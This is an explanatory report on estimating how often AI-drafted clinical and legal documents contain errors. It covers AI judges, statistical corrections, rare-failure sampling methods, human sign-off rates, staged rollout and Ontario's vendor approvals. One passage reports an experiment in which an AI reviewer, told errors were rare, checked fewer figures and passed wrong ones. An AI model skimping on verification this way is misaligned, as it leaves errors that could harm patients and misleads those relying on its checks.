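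All this depends on the judge finding planted errors about as often as natural ones, but planted errors are often easier to find. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the errors made by altering real citations but only 66% of those generated by a language model. If the hospital's judge also detected only 66% of natural errors, the 17 it found would imply 26 faulty drafts.

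The gap was far larger in *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), where models had to mark the exact words that were wrong in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. A planted error is a small change to an otherwise sound text, so the words around it tend to reveal it, but a model that invents something usually writes the surrounding sentences to fit. Models that did better on planted errors also tended to do better on real ones, so planted errors are more reliable for choosing between two judges than for estimating how much either will miss.

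Crudely planted errors make the problem worse. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the general meaning of an answer with its source. The detectors separated true answers from false ones perfectly when the false ones were answers to other questions, but they wrongly flagged every sound answer when the false ones were hallucinations written by ChatGPT. Most of those hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences from the source.

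Liu and colleagues took more care with their legal briefs. When they replaced a real case with an invented one, they changed every mention of it, so that a checker couldn't spot the fake by comparing it with a correct mention elsewhere. A hospital that plants a wrong dose should likewise change it in the history, the medication list and the follow-up plan. Liu and colleagues found misstatements of what a court had decided the hardest errors to plant convincingly, so they added statements that models had written, checking all 300 by hand.

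A middle way, which *Mycelium* (2026) calls "semi-natural", is to let the model make its own mistakes under conditions that make them more likely. In one dataset it describes, the model had to answer questions without the text it needed. The hospital could hide the medication history in 100 old files, have the model draft the letters, and compare the letters with the complete files. The deleted passages in Williams and colleagues' emergency notes had the same effect by accident. Errors produced this way are as fluent as natural ones, but hiding the medication history will produce mostly invented drugs and few mix-ups between old and current ones.

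The share of documents with planted errors also matters. Liu and colleagues put errors in half the documents, which is efficient for testing software. But clinicians who know that half the letters contain an error will probably read more carefully than usual. Planting one error in every 20 or 30 letters takes longer but gives a more realistic estimate of how many errors they catch.

### Correcting the judge's count

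It would be cheaper still to skip the flagged drafts and correct the judge's rate by calculation. The Rogan-Gladen formula, introduced earlier, does this. In the example, the judge flags 3.08% of drafts, and the formula gives (3.08% − 3%) / (85% − 3%), or 0.1%, the correct answer. But the hospital has to know the false alarm rate almost exactly:

| False alarm rate used | Estimated error rate | Faulty drafts in 20,000 |
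|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 0.34% | 69 |
| 2.9% | 0.22% | 44 |
| 3.0% | 0.10% | 20 |
| 3.1% | −0.02% | Below zero |

Nobody knows a false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, because measuring it that precisely would require clinicians to confirm that more than 100,000 letters were sound.

Choi and colleagues give a formula for how many expert labels this kind of correction needs. Even with an ideal mix of sound and faulty drafts to calibrate the judge, the hospital would need about 43 times as many labels as random checking needs for the same precision, even though the judge is right about 97% of the time overall. In the multiple-choice test, Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another, and calibrating the judge would have saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings. In a second test, with images, it would not have saved labels in any pairing.

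The correction can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue were below zero because the calibration used very few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets its estimate to zero whenever the judge flags a smaller share than its false alarm rate of 3.2%. This is reasonable for comparing reviewers, but a hospital that did the same could report 0% major errors based on a noisy calibration.

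A judge's calibration on one model's output also doesn't transfer safely to another's. In a test on biology questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found that one judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well for one model and hardly at all for another. If a single calibration is used for both, the corrected comparison can rank the worse model higher with high confidence. After the vendor changes its drafting model, the hospital would have to recalibrate the judge.

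Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and false alarms separately. Experts check a random subsample of the drafts the judge has read, and the difference between their rate and the judge's on that subsample corrects the judge's rate on all drafts:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all drafts + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the subsample)

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, under the name "difference estimator". Suppose clinicians check 600 random drafts and find no major errors, while the judge flagged 18 of them, or 3%. The estimate is the judge's flag rate across all drafts, 3.08%, plus the difference in the sample (0% − 3%), or 0.08%. If the judge had flagged 20 of the 600, the estimate would be −0.25%, and with 15 it would be 0.58%, though the clinicians' findings would be the same.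 The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.13 if the hospital ignored the judge.

A later version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are only loosely related to the experts'. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found it more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for yes-or-no verdicts. But the gain is small when errors are very rare. In the example, even the ideal weight would make 600 checked drafts only about as informative as 614. The hospital would also have to estimate that weight from the same drafts, and more than half of samples of 600 would contain no major errors. The weight would then be zero, and the method would give an error rate of 0% with an interval of zero width, as the bell-curve formula did.

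Mani and colleagues at Abridge, which makes AI note-takers, show that PPI++ can do worse than expert labels alone when there are few labels. This doesn't show in the usual interval, which is always narrower than the one from expert labels alone. Treating related documents as independent makes the intervals narrower still. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied the method to frames from television broadcasts, and the intervals that treated frames from the same broadcast as independent contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of runs.

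Both corrections fail here because the judge raises 599 false alarms for every 17 real errors it finds. Even a small uncertainty about the false alarms is larger than the error rate the hospital wants to measure. Confirming each flag by hand removes the false alarms from the count, so the two-stage screen suits major errors better than any statistical correction.

The gain is larger when errors are common. If 20% of the letters had a minor error and the judge found those with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, PPI++ with a well-estimated weight would make 300 expert-checked letters as informative as more than 900 without it. The hospital could use PPI++ to track minor errors from month to month and save its clinicians' time for reviewing drafts that might harm someone.

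## Estimating failures too rare to count

Screening and stratified sampling help experts find more errors, but someone still has to check enough documents for the errors to turn up. Estimating a failure rate p with a relative standard error r takes about 1/(p × r²) documents. If the hospital group's model gets a drug dose wrong in one letter in 10,000, estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take about a million letters.

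Researchers have adapted methods from engineering and physics to study rare failures of language models with far fewer runs than simple counting requires. Each method uses information beyond the number of failures and depends on an assumption that counting doesn't need.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in live use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability that input x occurs in live use and q(x) the probability that the tester draws it. After n draws,

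estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where f(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The identity behind this formula appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The estimate is right on average for any choice of q, as long as q can produce every input that fails.

Suppose one patient file in 1,000 lists the same drug at two different doses. A tester draws 1,000 files, 500 with conflicting doses and 500 ordinary ones, so each conflicting file has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100 of the letters drafted from the conflicting files contain a wrong dose and the ordinary letters contain none, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 5,000. The weighted estimate for risky and ordinary letters in the previous section is the simplest case of this formula.

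As with stratified sampling, a poor choice of q makes the estimate unstable. In this example, a single wrong dose in an ordinary file would raise the estimate elevenfold.

### Learning which inputs fail

A tester rarely knows in advance which inputs a model will get wrong. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used software to learn this for school arithmetic problems. They took nine word problems, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each version several times, and the researchers took each model's most common answer to a version as its final answer.

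The failures were concentrated on a few values. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues found such values with the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

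1. Give every value of every variable the same probability, and draw a batch of problems.
2. Keep the problems the model got wrong, and weight each one by p(x)/q(x).
3. Move each value's probability a tenth of the way towards its weighted share of the failures.
4. Draw a new batch with these probabilities, and repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix in some of the original equal probabilities, so that no problem becomes impossible to draw, and apply the importance sampling formula.

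If a variable has 20 possible values, each starts at 5%. A value that accounts for 80% of failures would rise to 12.5% after one round and about 54% after ten.

For Gemini on one problem, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to produce an equally narrow interval. The largest gain for any other combination of model and problem was about 17-fold, and many were between one and five. The 156-fold gain depended on taking a majority vote among 16 answers, which removes random mistakes and leaves the systematic ones. With a vote among four answers, the method saved almost no runs on the same problem. A hospital's model drafts each letter once, so its failures would probably be less concentrated.

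Kim and colleagues report each gain at the best batch size they tried, and only for settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. They could check the intervals because they had already collected the models' answers to every version of the problems. A hospital would have to choose its settings without knowing the true rate.

The estimates were precise enough to distinguish models that would look equally accurate on an ordinary test. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

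### Sampling from a more failure-prone model

A model can also fail on an input that it usually handles correctly, because each run may produce a different output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often this happens for a single input. They alter the model's internal activity to make the failure more common, then sample outputs from the altered version. To estimate the original model's failure rate, they weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They calculate both from each model's probabilities for successive words.

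The altered model has to stay close to the original, or a few outputs with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models and used a version of the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to alter the original.

In a test of five small open models on 313 requests that a model should refuse, the estimates generally matched direct counts from 10,000 outputs per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate failure probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. At that rate, 500 outputs from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

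The evidence that the estimates are accurate is weaker at a failure rate of one in 10,000 than at one in 1,000, because the direct counts are uncertain at the lower rate. A single failure in 10,000 outputs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any request that produced no failures in the direct count.

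Their second test measured hallucination, which is closer to document errors. Two models answered 20 questions worded to invite invented content, and an AI judge decided which answers contained any. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, but its advantage was smaller than for rarer failures.

An accurate estimate for one input may not apply to a similar one. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without changing their meaning, the probability of failure often changed by several orders of magnitude. A hospital would therefore need separate estimates for many patient files. At 500 drafts per file, 300 files would require 150,000 drafts.

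### Estimating how much training reduced an error

Vendors sometimes train a model to stop one kind of error, which can leave the error too rare to measure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the remaining rate by comparing the model before and after the training. Its examples are programming mistakes that software can detect automatically, such as comparing two passwords in a way that leaks information through how long the comparison takes.

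The method has three steps. The researchers first reverse the change that training made to the model's word probabilities, and continue past the original model until the error is common. They then decide how far along this path to measure by comparing the outputs' probabilities under the different versions, which doesn't require anyone to label errors. Finally, they label about 1,000 outputs at that point and calculate

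rate after training = amplified rate × e^(−slope × distance)

The slope is how fast the logarithm of the error rate rises along the path. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate it from the word probabilities of the faulty outputs, so one labelled batch is enough to estimate both the rate and the slope.

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 amplified outputs (12.1%) were faulty at 5.5 steps from the trained model. If the slope were 1.5 per step, the trained model's failure rate would be about one in 32,000. If it were 1.7, the rate would be about one in 95,000. A small error in the slope therefore changes the estimate greatly. The method also assumes that the slope stays the same all the way back to the trained model.

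Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Counting failures this rare directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same outputs. It worked well when an error had one form, but could be badly wrong when the error had several. In one programming task, the amplified model produced none of the faulty programs that the trained model wrote, and the importance sampling estimate was too low by a factor of about 75. The straight-line estimate was too high by a factor of 1.3.

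That problem would matter for discharge letters, since a model can get a medication wrong in many ways. The evidence so far comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. The method also needs word probabilities from both versions of the model, which a vendor would have but a hospital usually would not.

### Forecasting the worst case

Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the model is to fail on the worst input it will receive in live use. They assign each test input a failure probability, the share of outputs that fail when the model runs on that input many times. An input with no failures in the first few runs may still have a failure probability of 1% or 0.1%.

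They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

One input in n has at least that score. Extending the line to larger n gives the forecast. On this scale, a straight line means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the hospital group tests 1,000 files. According to the fitted line, one file in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. In base 10, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so it shrinks to two thirds of its value with each tenfold step:

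| Rarity of the file | −log₁₀ p | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1.00 | 9.9% |

The riskiest of a year's 50,000 files would have about a 10% chance of producing a faulty letter. The 500 riskiest files together would produce two or three faulty letters a year. But the forecast for the riskiest file depends heavily on the few highest scores in the test. If the one-in-1,000 file had a 0.5% chance instead of 1%, that forecast would fall from 9.9% to 3.4%.

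Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

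In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular output instead of sampling repeatedly. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Repeated sampling takes a lot of work when failures are rare. With 10,000 drafts for each of 1,000 files, the hospital group would have 10 million drafts to check.

The forecast also assumes that the test contains the same kinds of input as live use. Suppose one file in 5,000 belongs to a patient whose records from two hospitals were merged, and the model often fails on such files. A test of 1,000 files would contain none of them 82% of the time, but about ten would occur in a year. The forecast would then be based only on the other files and would leave out these failures.

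In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that such errors occur in practice. They used the method to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply to a real, toxic user message with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. They propose training the model until its highest scores fall closer to the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 in their two main experiments. A hospital can't use this solution on a vendor's model, because it can't retrain the model.

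### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

An event with a probability of one in 10,000 can be the last of four steps that each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened. Multilevel splitting estimates each of these larger probabilities and multiplies them. It needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to failure. For increasing thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure level,

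P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long response. They scored each response by its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses. The shortest of those responses set the first threshold. They then made small random changes to the 100 prompts, rejecting any change that took the response below the threshold, until they had 1,000 prompts again. They repeated the selection and the changes until the thresholds reached the length that counted as a failure.

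For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with failure set at 20,000 tokens, the steps were:

| Threshold | Share of the previous group that reached it |
|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives a failure probability of about one in 3,000. The run used 3,700 responses, and that many independent prompts would have produced only about one failure.

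A buyer could use this method without the vendor's help, because it requires only sending prompts and reading responses. But the estimate applies only to the distribution of prompts that the researchers constructed. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by as much as a hundredfold, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates for live use. The method's results agreed with direct counting in the four set-ups where the researchers compared them, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

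Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its prompts. They estimated how often very small models would choose a particular next word when the probability of that choice was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true rates came from more than four billion runs for each kind of input.

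Importance sampling on the inputs often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero. A common measure of error, the difference between the logarithms of the estimated and true rates, is undefined at zero, which makes methods hard to compare. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite, with a setting that controls how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At a setting of 1.5, tenfold errors in either direction receive about the same penalty. At 2, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is nearly five times that for a tenfold overestimate.

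Splitting did best or tied for best when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, a method that tended to overestimate did better. A hospital has good reason to penalize underestimates more, since underestimating the rate of wrong doses could harm patients.

### Which document errors these methods suit

None of these papers applied its method to professional documents judged by experts. Kim and colleagues mention medical and legal question answering as areas for future work. Angell and colleagues ran the closest test, on hallucination, but used an AI model as the judge.

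The main obstacle to using these methods on documents is that they estimate how often the check reports a failure, which may differ from how often the model fails. The AI judge from the previous section has a false alarm rate of 3%, so methods that relied on it would estimate a failure rate of about 3%, even if only one letter in 1,000 had a major error. The cross-entropy method could make the estimate worse by learning to pick the files that cause false alarms.

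Clinicians could confirm each flagged letter, but that would not find the errors the judge missed. Having them check every letter would cost more than direct counting. Kim and colleagues' smallest runs used 5,000 problems, and having two doctors check that many letters would cost £50,000 at the review costs used earlier. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 by direct counting would cost about £30,000.

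The methods also need a defined distribution of inputs. A hospital can't write down the probability of every possible patient file, but it can treat last year's files as the whole population and give each the same probability, which makes the weights easy to calculate. The resulting estimate won't cover new kinds of file, such as those created by a change of record system.

Failures also have to follow a pattern the method can use. Importance sampling over files works best if a few recognisable kinds of file cause most of the failures. Forecasting needs failure probabilities that rise smoothly from file to file, and splitting needs a score that shows when a letter is close to failing. If a vendor sets the temperature to zero, a file's measured failure probability will be close to 0% or 100%, so forecasting has no smooth tail to extrapolate.

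| Error | Automatic check | Likely pattern | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Compare the letter with the pharmacy record | Files with conflicting or recently changed doses | Yes, if the record is complete |
| Nonexistent citation | Look up the case in a database | Obscure cases and unusual topics | Yes, if the database is complete |
| Missing diagnosis | None that is reliable | Varies with the patient and the purpose of the letter | No |
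| Misread holding (what a court decided) | None that is reliable | Varies with the case and the argument | No |

Among clinical errors, a wrong dose is the best candidate for automated testing. Software can extract the drug, dose and frequency from the letter and compare them with the prescription. The tester can create more test files by changing the doses or adding an old medication list, much as Kim and colleagues changed the numbers in their problems. The comparison fails if the correct dose appears only in a doctor's free-text note, or if the pharmacy record doesn't yet include a change made at discharge.

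Nonexistent citations are also easy to check, but as Ovcharov's study showed, false alarms caused by gaps in the database can far outnumber real errors. Splitting would be harder to use here because a citation either exists or doesn't, and an invented case with a plausible name isn't measurably closer to being real.

A reviewer looking for a missing diagnosis has to decide which diagnoses the letter should contain, and even the best prompt described earlier missed most omissions. A hospital could automate part of this by checking that the letter mentions every diagnosis coded for the stay, but the check would miss any diagnosis nobody had coded. Finding a misread holding also takes judgment, since a lawyer has to read the case and decide whether it supports the argument.

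An automatic check that is good enough for these methods may also make them unnecessary for a single hospital group. The group could have the model draft letters for all 50,000 of last year's files and compare every dose with the pharmacy record. If the check is accurate and finds no wrong doses, the upper bound is about three letters a year.

Vendors have more use for rare-event methods. A company that drafts 10 million letters a year would produce ten wrong doses even at a rate of one in a million, and estimating that rate to within 10% by direct counting would take 100 million letters. The vendor also has the model's word probabilities, which the methods of Angell et al. and Reichherzer et al. require. If the vendor shares its estimate with the hospital group, the group will need to know which files the vendor used, because a rate estimated from simple medication lists may be far too low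 for patients with several conflicting lists.

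## Deciding whether to deploy, and what to keep checking

The hospital group has 300 clean letters and an upper bound of 0.99%. To decide whether that is good enough, it also has to set the number of harmful letters it would accept each year. It can then use that limit to calculate how many letters its clinicians need to check.

### Working back from tolerable harm

Suppose the group will accept ten letters a year, out of 50,000, that reach a patient's doctor with an uncorrected major error. Suppose also that the clinicians who sign the letters catch 70% of major errors. The drafts can then contain 10 / 0.3, or about 33, major errors a year, which is one in 1,500. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes about 4,500 clean letters. In general,

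letters to check ≈ 3 × letters a year × share of errors that signatories miss / errors tolerated a year

The 300 clean letters are compatible with about 500 major errors a year in the drafts, about 150 of which the signatories would miss.

| Share of major errors that signatories catch | Highest tolerable rate in drafts | Clean letters needed | Uncaught errors a year that 300 clean letters can't rule out |
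|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 50 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,500 | 4,500 | 150 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 | 250 |
| One third | 1 in 3,300 | 10,000 | 330 |
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 500 |

These figures don't include the earlier corrections for related letters and missed errors. If the reviewers find only 70% of major errors, the figure of 4,500 letters rises to about 6,400.

### How often signatories catch errors

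Fox and colleagues observe that vendors usually reassure buyers by pointing out that a clinician signs every note. The best-known experiment on this suggests that 70% is too optimistic. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

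With only four faulty drafts, the result depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. A hospital doctor who has treated the patient might do better. But almost a quarter of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study were faulty, whereas the group hopes for one in 1,500. At that rate, a clinician who signs 100 letters a year would see a major error about once in 15 years, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

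Clinicians did somewhat better in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which included 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions. When software highlighted source passages that the summary had probably left out, they found 60.3% themselves, without taking longer. The paper also reports 79.0%, but that includes omissions that the software highlighted and the clinicians didn't identify, so 60.3% is the safer figure for planning. To meet its safety target on one hospital's discharge summaries, the software had to highlight about two thirds of the sentences in the source record.

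In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), a radiologist checked 100 AI-drafted reports against the X-rays and found significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the radiologist checked them again, this time also seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, and found errors in 11, including the original eight. The first reading therefore caught at most 73% of the faulty reports. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds, so the improvement may have come from the extra time or the second look rather than the reasoning.

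The most favourable figure for human review comes from notes produced by speech recognition, where it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%, according to the review article *For the record*. Errors invented by a language model may be harder to catch, because they usually read well, whereas a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

All these people knew they were supposed to review the text, but in daily work some people sign documents without reading the whole draft. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documents at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70.3% of drafts line by line. If they found half of the errors in those drafts and none in the others, they would catch about 35% of all errors. Users who trusted the tools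 more checked less, even though 64% of the group had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

Signatories also differ in how much they correct. Taylor reports that in the pilot at Davis, the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who used AI note-takers, 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

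Until the hospital group has measured what share of major errors its own signatories catch, it would be prudent to assume they catch between a third and a half. The group would then need 7,500 to 10,000 clean letters instead of 4,500.

### Hurried and trusting reviewers

None of these studies measured how many errors clinicians catch in written drafts under time pressure. In the closest study, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The experts gave up a correct first answer for a wrong AI suggestion about 7% of the time. The time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also relied on the AI more when hurried. Earlier studies outside pathology had conflicting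 results on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation.

An expert can form an independent view of an image in seconds, but checking a dose in a letter means opening the patient's file. Time pressure may therefore harm the review of letters more than the review of images, though this is an untested guess.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

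A better model may also make people check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that takes time and assumes that workers weigh this time against the harm from a missed error. Under these assumptions, a worker who knows the true error rate lets through the same share of faulty documents however good the drafts are, until the drafts are so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Up to that point, better drafts save time but don't make the final documents safer. For the hospital group, halving the error rate in drafts would leave just as many errors in the final documents if signatories checked less carefully and their catch rate fell from 70% to 40%.

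Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked business briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer in the drafts than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may behave differently, but hospital staff who are told that 300 letters were flawless could well check less too.

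### Releasing the model in stages

The group doesn't have to choose between 50,000 letters a year and none. It can increase the number as the evidence accumulates. If clinicians check 200 letters a week and find no major errors, the original 300 will have grown to 4,500 after 21 weeks. At each point, the upper bound shows how many letters a year the model could draft without exceeding ten uncaught errors, assuming that signatories catch 70%:

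| Weeks | Clean letters so far | Upper bound | Letters a year the model could draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 0.27% | 12,300 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 0.13% | 25,600 |
| 21 | 4,500 | 0.07% | 50,000 |

The audit needs 200 letters a week, but at the start the model would draft only about 65 live ones. The rest can be unsigned drafts, which the model writes for patients whose doctors are writing their own letters. Nobody sends these drafts, so they test the model without risk to patients. The audit should sample both kinds at random from every ward that will eventually use the model.

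Auditors who didn't sign the live letters should compare both the draft and the signed version of each with the patient's file. The draft shows how often the model makes errors, and the signed version shows what the patient's doctor receives. Editing can add errors as well as remove them. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists used AI drafts to answer patients' questions. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing the text directly, but it introduced errors.

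Checking only signed letters would avoid assumptions about signatories, but it would take 15,000 clean letters, or 75 weeks. It would be quicker to estimate the signatories' catch rate from more common errors. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* plans a study in which physicians record every error they find when they approve an AI-written discharge document. If the hospital's auditors found 40 minor errors in drafts and the signatories had corrected 18 of them, the catch rate for minor errors would be 45%. Planting major errors in drafts would show whether signatories catch a larger share of those.

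### Deciding when to stop

Checking the results every week does no harm if a single major error halts the expansion. The group can expand too far only if an unsafe model produces a long enough run of clean letters, and the chance of that is at most 5% however often anyone checks.

Extending the audit after an error is dangerous because each extension gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. Suppose the auditors find one major error in the 3,000th letter. The usual bound for one error would fall below one in 1,500 after about 7,100 letters, so the group might carry on until then. If it found a second error, it could continue to 9,400, and after a third to 11,600. A model with a true rate of exactly one in 1,500 would pass the first test 5% of the time, but nearly 11% of the time if the group allowed all three extensions.

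The group can prevent this by dividing the 5% among the tests in advance. For example, it could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing the model at the first test, then halve that chance at each later test. The total chance of passing an unsafe model would stay below 5%. The model would pass after about 5,500 letters with no major error, 9,600 with at most one, or 13,500 with at most two. The first test needs 1,000 more letters, but one unlucky error no longer ends the trial.

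The plan also needs a rule for when to restrict the model again. For instance, the model could go back to unsigned drafts if auditors find two major errors in the first 600 letters they check. If the true rate were one major error in 1,500 letters, this would happen only about 6% of the time.

### After an update

The count restarts after any of the changes described earlier, such as a new model or letter template. If the vendor updates the model every three months, an audit of 200 letters a week would reach only about 2,600 of the 4,500 needed before starting again. The group would have to check about 350 letters a week or negotiate a contract that keeps each version for six months.

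The old version can stay in use while the new one writes unsigned drafts. If the vendor withdraws the old version immediately, the number of live letters should drop to what the new version's own clean letters justify. The count of clean letters can carry over to the new version only if both versions write the same letters from the old files.

After full release, a smaller audit can help detect sudden deterioration. If clinicians check 50 random drafts a week and the major error rate jumps to one in 100, they will find the first error after about two weeks on average, or after about 20 weeks if the rate rises to only one in 1,000.

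Editing records could give an earlier warning. Taylor recommends tracking what share of notes physicians edit heavily and what share they leave untouched, because the tool or the physicians' vigilance may change over time. A rise in untouched letters could mean better drafts or less careful reading, so interpreting it requires an audit. Corrections to particular details are easier to interpret. Clinicians often change names, medication doses and details of tests, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* A sudden rise in dose corrections would be a good reason to check more letters that week.

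### How Ontario approved 20 vendors

Ontario's approach shows what can happen when a buyer doesn't start from a tolerable error rate. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, invited companies that sell AI note-takers to bid for a place on a list of approved vendors. It played every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20 vendors that won approval:

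- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a domestic presence in Ontario counted for 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 on accuracy.

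The vendors also produced their notes without the evaluators watching. The vendors had to declare that the notes were unedited, but the auditor pointed out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times. Doctors who use the tools don't have to confirm in the software that they have checked a note.

Two consultations can't establish an error rate. Even a vendor with two perfect notes could have errors in up to 78% of its notes. The results also don't show that 60% of products usually get drugs wrong, because every vendor was tested on the same two recordings and one may have contained a drug name that was hard to hear. But the test did find serious faults, and the scoring gave them almost no weight.

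Physicians objected to the audit, according to the medical journal JMIR, and one geriatrician told the journal that his AI note-taker got him home 30 minutes earlier. Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases and to explore whether vendors could make doctors confirm their review.

### What the rules require

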